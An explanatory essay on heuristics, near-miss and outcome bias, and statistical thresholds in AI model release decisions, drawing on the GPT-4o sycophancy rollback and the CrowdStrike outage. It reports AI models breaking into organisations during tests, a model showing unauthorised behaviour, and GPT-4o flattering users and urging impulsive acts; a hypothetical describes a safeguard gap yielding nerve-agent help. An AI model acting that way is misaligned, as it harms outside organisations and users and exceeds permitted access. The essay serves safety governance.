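# Heuristics and Go or No-Go Thresholds in AI Release Decisions

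## What a release decision weighs and how it goes wrong

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to deploy a new model, hold it back, or deploy it with restrictions. It covers use inside the company as well as public release, since developers often use their newest models internally first. The people deciding have test results, but they also have a launch date, a record of earlier releases and a product they know well. They often rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making a judgement from a few cues and ignoring the rest. One proposed correction is a go or no-go threshold, a limit the developer sets before the results are in, along with what it will do if the model crosses that limit.

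### What arrives, and who decides

Most of the evidence comes from tests. Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software. In red-teaming, people attack the model and its safeguards as a hostile user would. User trials can compare how far people get on a risky task with and without the model, and outside evaluators may submit their own reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds literature reviews, market analyses, expert advice, monitoring after release, investigations of serious incidents, and "insights from other deployed models". Experience with an older model is fair evidence about a new one, but how useful it is depends on how similar the two are.

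Combining evaluations, usage data and incident reports into one usable picture of risk is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how developers handle the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. The procedure is simple in principle. The developer compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand, releases the system if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards and assesses again.

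At Amazon and OpenAI, the company's own leadership makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which the testing team reports any model that exceeds a critical capability threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the report on safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". The paper found no clear mention of anyone at Amazon whose job is to challenge management on these decisions. According to Alex Goryachev's personal website, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. Leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the people who rule on safety are presumably also responsible for the launch. Decisions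 about internal use are less visible, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that many developers have no formal governance for them.

OpenAI made different release decisions about two models in September 2026. Early in the month it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's written release policy. The model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and announced before the launch that only a group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. It had also slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the end of the month the company held back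 the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

### Two errors, one of them easy to miss

A mistaken release is one that the developer should have held back, given what it could have known at the time. A reckless release is therefore mistaken even if it happens to do no harm, while a careful release that ends badly may not be. A needless hold delays a system that was safe enough to release.

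The cost of a hold shows up at once. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nobody has shown that this hold was needless. But anyone could put a length on it the day it began. (Investors did not obviously mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's price is thin evidence of anything.)

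The harm from a mistaken release tends to come later and fall on other people, and the developer may never trace it. The clearest recent evidence comes from tests, not public releases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which its staff had established only after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, and the public heard of it in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Google may have known for part of those four months without saying so. In tests a developer can at least search its own records, but it may have much less evidence when a stranger misuses a released model.

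Another problem is that holding back a dangerous model prevents the harm that would have shown the hold was justified. From inside the company, a wise hold looks the same as a needless one, since both bring a delay and no visible harm, and a lucky release looks the same as a sound one. People who learn only from what they can see will drift towards releasing.

### The expected-cost rule

How much risk is worth taking to avoid a delay? Let *p* be the probability that releasing now causes a harm that waiting would avert, *H* the size of that harm, and *D* the cost of waiting, with *H* and *D* in the same unit. Releasing now has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Waiting costs *D*. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

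*p* × *H* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D*/*H*.

With *D* = 10 and *H* = 1,000, the break-even probability is 10/1,000, or 1%. If *p* is 0.5%, the expected harm is 5, so the developer should release. If *p* is 2%, the expected harm is 20, so the developer should wait.

*p* covers only harm that waiting would avert. If six more weeks would neither reveal a flaw nor fix one, *p* is zero however dangerous the model is, and the hold achieves nothing. Anthropic's delay had a purpose in this sense, since the company used it to move technical staff onto security and alignment work and to set up computing systems that better protect the model from theft.

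Now suppose the decision-makers misjudge *p* by a factor of five, with the same *D* and *H*.

| True *p* | Cheaper choice (expected cost) | If they judge *p* five times too low | If they judge *p* five times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release (1) | Release, no loss | Release, no loss |
| 0.4% | Release (4) | Release, no loss | Hold at a cost of 10, a loss of 6 |
| 3% | Hold (10) | Release at a cost of 30, a loss of 20 | Hold, no loss |
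| 8% | Hold (10) | Hold, no loss | Hold, no loss |

People who judge *p* to be a fifth of its true value release every model whose true *p* is below 5%. Just under that line, they accept an expected harm of almost 50 to save 10, a net loss of almost 40. People who judge *p* to be five times its true value hold every model whose true *p* is above 0.2%. Just over that line, they give up 10 to avert an expected harm of about 2, a net loss of almost 8. In general, underestimating *p* by a factor *k* loses at most (*k* − 1) × *D*, which is *k* times the maximum loss from overestimating it by the same factor, (1 − 1/*k*) × *D*.

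That is a reason to lean towards a hold when *p* is uncertain, but not a conclusive one. If *p* is between 0.2% and 1% for most models, a developer that always adjusts its estimate upwards will accept many small delays to avoid a few large losses.

A factor of five seems plausible. Ziosi and colleagues note that for some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, no relevant historical data exist. They also report why the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level believed to be dangerous. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, the model may gain abilities after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. Each of these makes the estimate of *p* too low. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the margin.

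The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted. A company bears most of *D* itself, while much of *H* falls on outsiders. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own break-even point in the example rises from 1% to 10%. *D* can also include more than lost revenue. Users go without a useful system while they wait, and Amodei, who argues for slowing down, also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

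Releasing a model with restricted access is a third option. If the true *p* is 2%, a full release has an expected loss of 20 and a hold has an expected loss of 10. If the restrictions add a loss of 3 from reduced use but cut *p* to 0.4%, the total expected loss is 3 + 4 = 7, less than for either of the other options. The size of the reduction in *p* is also an estimate.

### Are heuristics errors or tools?

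The people at a release meeting don't know *p*, so they have to estimate it, and people often use heuristics to make estimates. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether relying on them is a weakness.

The sceptical view of heuristics starts with *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which Tversky and Kahneman described people judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a type, by how easily examples come to mind, or by adjusting from the first number they see. They thought such rules "quite useful" in general but sometimes the cause of "severe and systematic errors". In one experiment, subjects read personality sketches that supposedly came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions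 by a factor of more than five, but subjects gave nearly the same answers in both. Even when a sketch contained no information about the person's profession, subjects put the chance that it described an engineer at 50%, whatever the mix.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people grow more confident when their evidence is consistent, even if the pieces agree only because they repeat one another. At a release meeting, five test reports that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if all five teams prompted the model in the same way and missed the same problem.

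Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators object that experiments in this tradition were designed to catch people breaking the laws of logic or probability, and so gave heuristics a bad reputation. They instead tested how well heuristics predict compared with more complex methods. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports one such test across 20 data sets, with tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The methods included multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for every cue, and tallying, which counts the cues with equal weight. A third method, take-the-best, goes through the cues in order of how often each has been right, stops at the first one that separates the two options, and ignores the rest. Regression fitted the data it had already seen better than either simple rule did, but predicted new data worse than both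 because it had fitted its weights partly to noise. Take-the-best predicted new data most accurately, using 2.4 cues on average against 7.7 for regression.

The camps are closer than this suggests. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, treat how well a heuristic works as an empirical question, and Tversky and Kahneman never claimed that heuristics always fail. On when to trust an expert's intuition, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a consensus since the 1990s that real skill emerges only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, name two: the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and people must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which includes good feedback. Klein came to the question by studying fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often excellent.

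Gigerenzer's conditions are different. Tallying tends to beat regression when the outcome is hard to predict, past cases are few relative to the number of cues, and the cues overlap. But to use take-the-best, people must identify the best cue from past cases with known outcomes, and that cue stays reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. So feedback and stability matter here too.

### Which conditions a new model meets

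Release decisions fit Gigerenzer's description of where simple rules do well. A developer has a handful of past launches and dozens of overlapping test scores, and the outcome it is trying to predict is rare and hard to foresee. A formula that fitted a separate weight to every score would probably be worthless. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, argue that most organisations face this sort of uncertainty rather than calculable risk. That is a problem for the expected-cost rule too, since its *p* is a guess. A go or no-go threshold is a simple rule that compares one cue with one limit and ignores everything else. Some simple rule is probably the right kind of tool, but the one that comes to mind in the meeting may not be a good one.

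Developers hear quickly about ordinary faults because users complain, but they get poor feedback on severe harm. At a true *p* of 3%, severe harm would follow about one release in 33, and the developer might not learn of it even then. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others, such as auditors who handle accounts receivable well and signs of fraud poorly. A release team could likewise be expert at predicting how customers will respond to a model without being comparably skilled at predicting catastrophic misuse.

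The environment is not stable either. Developers build each new model to do things the last one could not, and when OpenAI assessed Astra, it had no earlier model at the Critical level to compare it with. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Release decisions look much more like intelligence analysis. The people making them may not notice when their intuitions don't rest on skill, because such intuitions feel the same as skilled ones, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

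When people lack the skill to answer a hard question, they tend to answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, when people are told that a student read fluently at four and are asked to guess her final grades, most pick grades as impressive as her early reading. Whether a model will cause serious harm is also a hard question, and reviewers may instead answer the easier question of whether the last model did.

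## Recent success as a reason to release

"The last model did no harm" is usually true and is some evidence about the next one, but people tend to give it too much weight. They count near misses as proof of safety, and even a record with no near misses is weaker evidence about rare harm than most people expect.

### How a lucky escape becomes a success

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but by chance did not. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses the phrase "chance-dependent good outcomes", which excludes cases where someone averts a disaster at the last minute.

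Suppose a developer releases a model with a gap in its safeguards, so that a request phrased in a certain way gets real help with making a nerve agent. The first person to find the phrasing happens to be a security researcher, who reports it, and the developer closes the gap in an afternoon. Nobody was harmed, so the developer counts the release as a success. At the next launch meeting, people feel more comfortable with this kind of risk. They agree to one week of testing where they would once have insisted on three, even though they would correctly say, if asked, that malicious users have not become less likely to find such gaps.

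When chance averts a harm, people record the event as a success. Their sense of danger falls although the calculated risk hasn't changed, and their next choice is riskier. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested the later steps of this sequence in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. A manager whose mission survives by luck therefore doesn't learn from colleagues that anything went wrong.

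A second set of studies examined what people do after a near miss. It included a computer exercise in which participants entered each day's operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Student participants received payoffs. In one experiment, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read a final paragraph with near-miss information. People with near-miss information perceived less risk and tended to choose the riskier alternative.

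Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people perceived less risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering the probability they would assign to failure. They had considered whether people were sensibly lowering that estimate, since a near miss is new information. They speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the probability from applying rules, so one can change without the other. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later summary for disaster planners, attributes the change to how people perceive the danger or its consequences. In the expected-cost rule, this means people leave *p* unchanged and act as though *H* were smaller.

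If that is right, putting the probability on a slide won't help much, because the people in the meeting already accept it. Asking whether their estimate has changed won't help either, since they can truthfully say it hasn't.

### The same event, told two ways

Whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions. Seeing them as disasters that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. It also held among groups with different levels of expertise in the hazard.

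Dillon calls the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". The nerve-agent gap supports either. The company could report that it closed the gap within hours of the report, which is a resilient account, or that the public was protected only because of who found the gap first, which is a vulnerable one. Developers will usually find the resilient account easier to write because it describes something their staff did well.

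The benefit of the vulnerable version is less clear. Dillon describes it as counteracting the reassuring effect, and compares people who read a near miss as a sign of vulnerability with people who read it as reassuring. The vulnerable version may do little more than restore the caution people would have had without a near miss. That would still be useful, but a company that responds to a near miss by describing it in frightening terms hasn't necessarily become more careful than it was before.

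There is also reason to doubt how far the basic effect extends outside experiments. ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) quotes the same three researchers as saying that people who escape damage by chance then "make decisions consistent with a perception that the situation is less risky", but much of this research uses imagined or simulated hazards. Dillon describes a study of real evacuations by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, where some people had already evacuated, and struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran followed, Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The premature evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. Near-miss bias is probably real, but it does not necessarily dominate every decision made after an escape.

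### Outcome bias, on the court and in the cockpit

Near-miss bias is closely related to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Outcome bias is hard to study in most organisations because good decisions tend to turn out better, so an observer can't easily separate the quality of a decision from luck. Close basketball games make this easier. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one point, so a sensible coach should respond to both results in much the same way.

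Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when their team had been expected to lose. The study covered over 20,000 NBA games. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price says coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The result gave them almost no information to justify this, since teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical winning percentages over the five games before and the five games after.

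The researchers also looked at opponents' free throws, which are shot without interference. A coach has almost no influence on how accurately opponents shoot them, and the opponents' luck does not predict the next game. Even so, when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters. The effect is small, but there would be none if coaches judged only their own team's play.

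Accounts of the main effect agree on its direction but differ on its size. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, coaches changed the line-up a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses. That would make a change about 33% more likely after a narrow loss, roughly double Price's figure. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, reproduced the NBA result and found the same bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. They also found that the bias had weakened over time.

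This evidence doesn't show whether coaches change too much after narrow losses or too little after narrow wins. Platt thinks they do both, and describes the narrow winners as complacent. A developer whose last launch went well is in a similar position to the narrow winners, but it knows only that there was no disaster, not how close it came to one. Coaches also play many games a season and learn each result the same night, which is far better feedback than a release team gets about severe harm. If coaches still show outcome bias, there is little reason to expect release teams to be free of it.

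Experience may not protect people from outcome bias. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Each read four scenarios that ended well or badly, such as one in which a pilot continued an approach although the weather radar showed heavy rain ahead. When the ending was good, the pilots judged the decision to be better and less risky, and said they would be more likely to make the same choice. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command showed the bias as much as the others. However, with only 60 participants the researchers could have missed a modest difference, and the pilots were answering an online survey rather than flying.

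Outcome bias affects what goes into the record as well as how people read it. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that when a launch history lists only passes and failures, a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure. Adding near misses helps only if people report them. Peter Madsen, a business professor who studied anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights, found that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's safety climate was poor (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). A record can therefore look cleanest when people pay least attention to safety. AI developers face a similar problem, since Anthropic established Claude's break-ins only by going back through its test records.

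### How much a clean record proves

Now suppose that the record is accurate and contains no near misses. A developer has made *n* releases and none of them has caused serious harm. Let *f* be the probability that any one release fails in this way, and assume for the moment that *f* is the same each time and that the releases are independent. The probability of *n* clean releases in a row is then

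(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The chance of a clean record is high when *f* is low, but it can be fairly high even when *f* is not. If *f* is 3%, which is three times the break-even probability in the earlier example, the chance of 24 clean releases is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%.

To find out which failure rates a clean record rules out, look for the value of *f* at which the record would have been a surprise. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%, which gives

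(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*. So *n* × *f* ≈ 3, or

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. For 24 trials the rule gives 12.5%, and the exact figure is 11.7%. The space shuttle had flown 24 missions when NASA launched Challenger in January 1986 and lost the crew. Over the preceding years, engineers had grown used to damaged seals because nothing bad had followed, a process known as normalisation of deviance.

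The limit means that if the true failure rate were 11.7%, a run of 24 clean trials would still happen one time in 20. Higher rates would make such a run even less likely, and lower rates are all compatible with it. The limit is easy to misread as the failure rate itself, or as a 95% chance that the rate is below 11.7%.

A launch team usually wants a single best estimate instead of a limit. Pierre Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, supplies one. It starts from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean trials, each possible rate *f* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *f*)ⁿ, since that is how well it predicted the record. The average of *f* under those weights is

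∫ *f* (1 − *f*)ⁿ d*f* ÷ ∫ (1 − *f*)ⁿ d*f* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 24 clean trials this comes to 1/26, or about 3.8%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit, exact | Rule of three (3/*n*) | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 16.7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.10% |

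A developer that wanted a clean record alone to bring the upper limit below the 1% break-even point would need about 300 releases.

Laplace's starting assumption puts the chance of failure at one half before any trials, but hardly anyone believes that half of all model releases would cause serious harm. A more reasonable starting point makes the clean record matter less. Suppose the team begins with an estimate of 1%, held about as firmly as if it had already seen one failure in 100 trials. After 24 clean releases, it should estimate 1/124, or about 0.8%. Nearly all of its confidence comes from its initial estimate, so it needs good reasons for that estimate.

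Near misses also change this estimate, and finding them reassuring can be more reasonable than the experiments might suggest. Suppose 6 of the 24 releases had a gap like the one in the nerve-agent example, and chance averted the harm every time. If the team knows from other evidence that about half of such gaps end in harm, its estimate should be 6/24 × 1/2, or 12.5% per release, compared with the 3.8% it would get by ignoring the near misses. But if it has no idea how often such gaps end in harm, the six escapes are themselves evidence about that. The rule of succession puts the chance that the next gap ends in harm at 1/8, and the estimate becomes 6/24 × 1/8, or about 3.1%, slightly lower than if the team ignored the near misses. Whether near misses should raise or lower the estimate therefore depends on whether the team has independent evidence of how often such gaps end in harm. Dillon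 and Tinsley gave their participants failure data, which makes it harder to justify the participants' reassurance in this way.

### Rare faults and very large numbers

Developers run many more tests than releases, so they can rule out much lower failure rates per conversation than per release. But they also serve so many people that much lower rates matter.

A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 1,000 test conversations. If the model then has 10 million conversations with the public, the fault will appear about 1,000 times. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a fault rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 appearances in the same 10 million conversations. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 fault.

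Those figures assume that test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Red-teamers search for faults on purpose, so 1,000 well-chosen attacks can reveal more than 1,000 ordinary chats. If skilled attackers trigger the fault 50 times as often as ordinary users do, it will appear in one of every 200 attempts, and the chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts drops below 1%. This works only for faults the testers have thought to look for. Hostile users also search on purpose, so how often ordinary users trigger a fault may be a very poor guide to how often it will lead to harm.

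### When the record does count

A record without failures is good evidence for release when it comes from independent trials of the same system in the same use, but any one of these conditions can fail even if the others hold.

Each new model is almost by definition a different system from its predecessors, so 24 clean releases of earlier models do not count as 24 trials of the 25th. The record is still some evidence about the company, including whether its testing and monitoring usually work. It is weaker evidence about a hazard that no earlier model was capable of producing.

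A model's users can also change. If the testers who first got Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions used them for a month without incident, that would be decent evidence that it is safe to give similar people access, but poor evidence that it is safe to give criminals access.

Suppose testers build a suite of 1,000 prompts by writing 20 and making 50 small variations on each. If the model treats all the variations of a prompt alike, the developer has effectively run only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14% rather than 0.3%.

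This also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice only a quarter of serious failures, 24 apparently clean releases put an upper limit of 11.7% on the rate of noticed failures, and so about 47% on the rate of all serious failures. If the method of checking cannot detect a failure, a clean record of any length is no evidence that the failure is absent.

When the conditions hold, a record of success can quickly become strong evidence. An unchanged model that has had 300,000 ordinary conversations without showing a particular visible fault probably shows it in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. This is a good reason to widen access in stages, because each stage produces evidence about the same system that more people will then use. It is also why going back to an older version is often a sound response when a new one misbehaves.

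### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

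Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests and A/B tests generally looked good. The A/B tests compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users on the old one. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its deployment tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model because users had liked it.

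The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger user trial would probably not have caught the fault. People tend to like agreement, so a model that flattered users would probably do well in a test of whether they liked it. The model had also been trained partly on thumbs-up data, so the A/B tests partly measured the same preference that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI accepts that the tests lacked the right signals to detect it. The rule of three does not help here, because the trials could not detect this kind of failure.

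OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". Agreeing merely because it went badly would be outcome bias, but on balance the release looks mistaken even given only what the company knew that day. It knew that experienced testers had doubts, that sycophancy was a possible problem, and that it had no launch test for it. Testers who rely on feel may also doubt many updates that turn out fine, in which case holding every release over a vague complaint would cause many needless delays. OpenAI does not say how often this happens. But waiting would have done little harm here, because the update was a set of improvements to a model that people were already using, and a few more days would have let the testers work out what was bothering them.

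OpenAI then changed its review process. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. It concluded that no launch is "small", having not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

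Earlier success contributed more directly to a failure outside AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. In its preliminary review that month, the company said it had released the update because it had tested that type of update in March, trusted the automatic checker that examined each new one, and had deployed the type successfully before.

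There had been four successes, one in March and three in April. Even if they had been perfectly representative trials of the July update, they would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

The four earlier updates were imperfect trials, as CrowdStrike's later root cause analysis shows. This type of update had 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. The earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update required a specific value there, and a bug in the checker let it through. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Four hundred more updates like the first four would also have run smoothly without revealing the fault.

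Installing the update on a few ordinary Windows machines first would have meant a short delay and almost certainly exposed the fault. CrowdStrike instead sent it to customers without a staged rollout, and later promised to introduce one for such updates.

CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, much faster than OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. But the withdrawal did little for machines that had already crashed, many of which needed manual repair. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o from its own servers, but it could not take back the advice the new version had already given. A developer that can undo a release quickly and completely can reasonably rely on a short record of earlier successes, because a mistake does less harm. If it publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, it can't recall them, so earlier successes are a much weaker reason to release.

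## Familiarity as a reason to release

People also trust a model because it seems familiar. A team that has worked with one version for a year may approve the next with little debate because it has a similar name, design and purpose. This is the familiarity heuristic, in which people in a setting they know repeat what they did last time instead of working the problem out again. It saves effort and usually works until something important changes while the setting looks the same.

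### Knowing a system and being used to it

People tend to see more risk in things they don't know. *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?*, a study of horticulturists, describes earlier research in which lay people judged a hazard partly by how familiar it was, how much they dreaded it and whether they could control it. A survey, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, found that members of the public saw less risk in nanotechnology the more familiar they were with it. Even those most familiar with it were more worried than academics, officials and business people.

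Surveys like this can't separate complacency from good information, because someone who knows a technology well may have sound reasons to worry less about it. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, tried to remove knowledge from the comparison by asking students to rate the harmfulness of invented food additives from 1 to 7. Additives with awkward names, such as Hnegripitrom, averaged 4.12, and those with easier names, such as Magnalroxate, averaged 3.70. In a second experiment the gap was wider, and students also thought the awkwardly named additives were newer, which explained part of the gap. In a third, invented amusement-park rides with awkward names seemed more likely to make people sick but also more exciting. If the students had merely disliked the names, they should have found those rides less exciting.

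Only 70 students took part in the three experiments, and the result has not held up well. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* reports that the effect did not appear with newly invented names, except in a final study where ease of pronunciation was confounded with word length. A feeling of familiarity may well lower perceived risk even when people have no real knowledge, but this research is weak evidence for that.

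Knowing a model, as opposed to merely having been exposed to it, helps people predict what it will do. An engineer who knows a model can say which attacks will get past its safeguards and what a change in training will probably do, and tests can check those predictions. A year of using the same model to draft emails teaches very little about how it would behave with access to a bank's network. Reviewers could check whether they have knowledge or only exposure by writing down their predictions of the new model's test results before seeing them. If they predict no better than an outsider who has only the old model's scores, their familiarity isn't adding much.

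### Avalanche accidents on familiar slopes

The most influential evidence on familiarity in real danger comes from skiers and snowmobilers. *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2002) looked for signs of four heuristics in 598 accidents in the United States. Its summary of the main findings named three of them as significant in many accidents, and familiarity was not one of these. Familiarity became more prominent in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004), which extended the work to six heuristics and 715 accidents between 1972 and 2003. A friend of McCammon's, an experienced skier, had died on a popular route in an area the friend had visited less than a week before.

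McCammon gave each accident an exposure score that combined seven warning signs:

- an obvious avalanche path
- fresh snow or wind-blown snow in the last 48 hours
- cliffs, gullies or trees that would make a slide worse
- an official hazard rating of "considerable" or higher
- other recent avalanches nearby
- thawing
- signs of unstable snow, such as cracking

He chose signs that rescuers and witnesses would have noticed as easily as the victims would. Almost three-quarters of the accidents had at least three of these signs. He then compared the scores of accidents with and without a cue for each heuristic.

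| Heuristic | Accidents compared | Higher exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 211 on familiar terrain, 56 on unfamiliar | Familiar terrain |
| Consistency (sticking to an earlier decision) | 253 with strong commitment to a goal, 138 with weak | Strong commitment |
| Acceptance (seeking others' approval) | 109 with mixed-gender parties, 371 with all-male | Mixed-gender parties |
| Expert halo (crediting a leader with skill) | 133 with a clear leader, 465 without | Clear leader, especially an unskilled one |
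| Social facilitation (acting differently near others) | 211 where the party had met other people, 97 where it had not | Met other people, though parties without formal training showed some sign of the reverse |
| Scarcity (wanting the first tracks) | 31 on untracked slopes, 180 on tracked, all after meeting other people | Untracked slopes |

In almost half of the accidents where McCammon could establish the party's training, at least one person had taken a formal avalanche course, yet trained parties did not have significantly lower exposure scores. The rise in scores on familiar terrain was largest among the most highly trained, who faced about as many warning signs on slopes they knew as people with little or no training.

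Scores also rose with the number of cues present, with a correlation of 0.56 for the most highly trained parties and 0.29 for the untrained. McCammon points out that thorough accident reports tend to record more warning signs and more cues, which could explain some of the correlation. Still, a release decision can easily involve a familiar model, a public launch date, a respected chief scientist and a rival about to launch, all at once.

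### The trips that ended safely

McCammon studied only accidents, not the trips on which nothing happened, and he warned that his data could show correlation but not cause. Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, argue that avalanche teachers overlooked this warning. If 99% of all skiers use a heuristic, it will turn up in nearly every accident whether or not it causes any.

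Of the 267 accidents that McCammon could classify, 211, or 79%, happened on familiar slopes. These counts don't include the share of all trips made on familiar slopes, so they can't establish whether those slopes are more dangerous. If skiers make 90% of their trips on familiar slopes, those slopes are less than half as dangerous per trip as unfamiliar ones. If they make only 60% of their trips there, familiar slopes are about two and a half times as dangerous.

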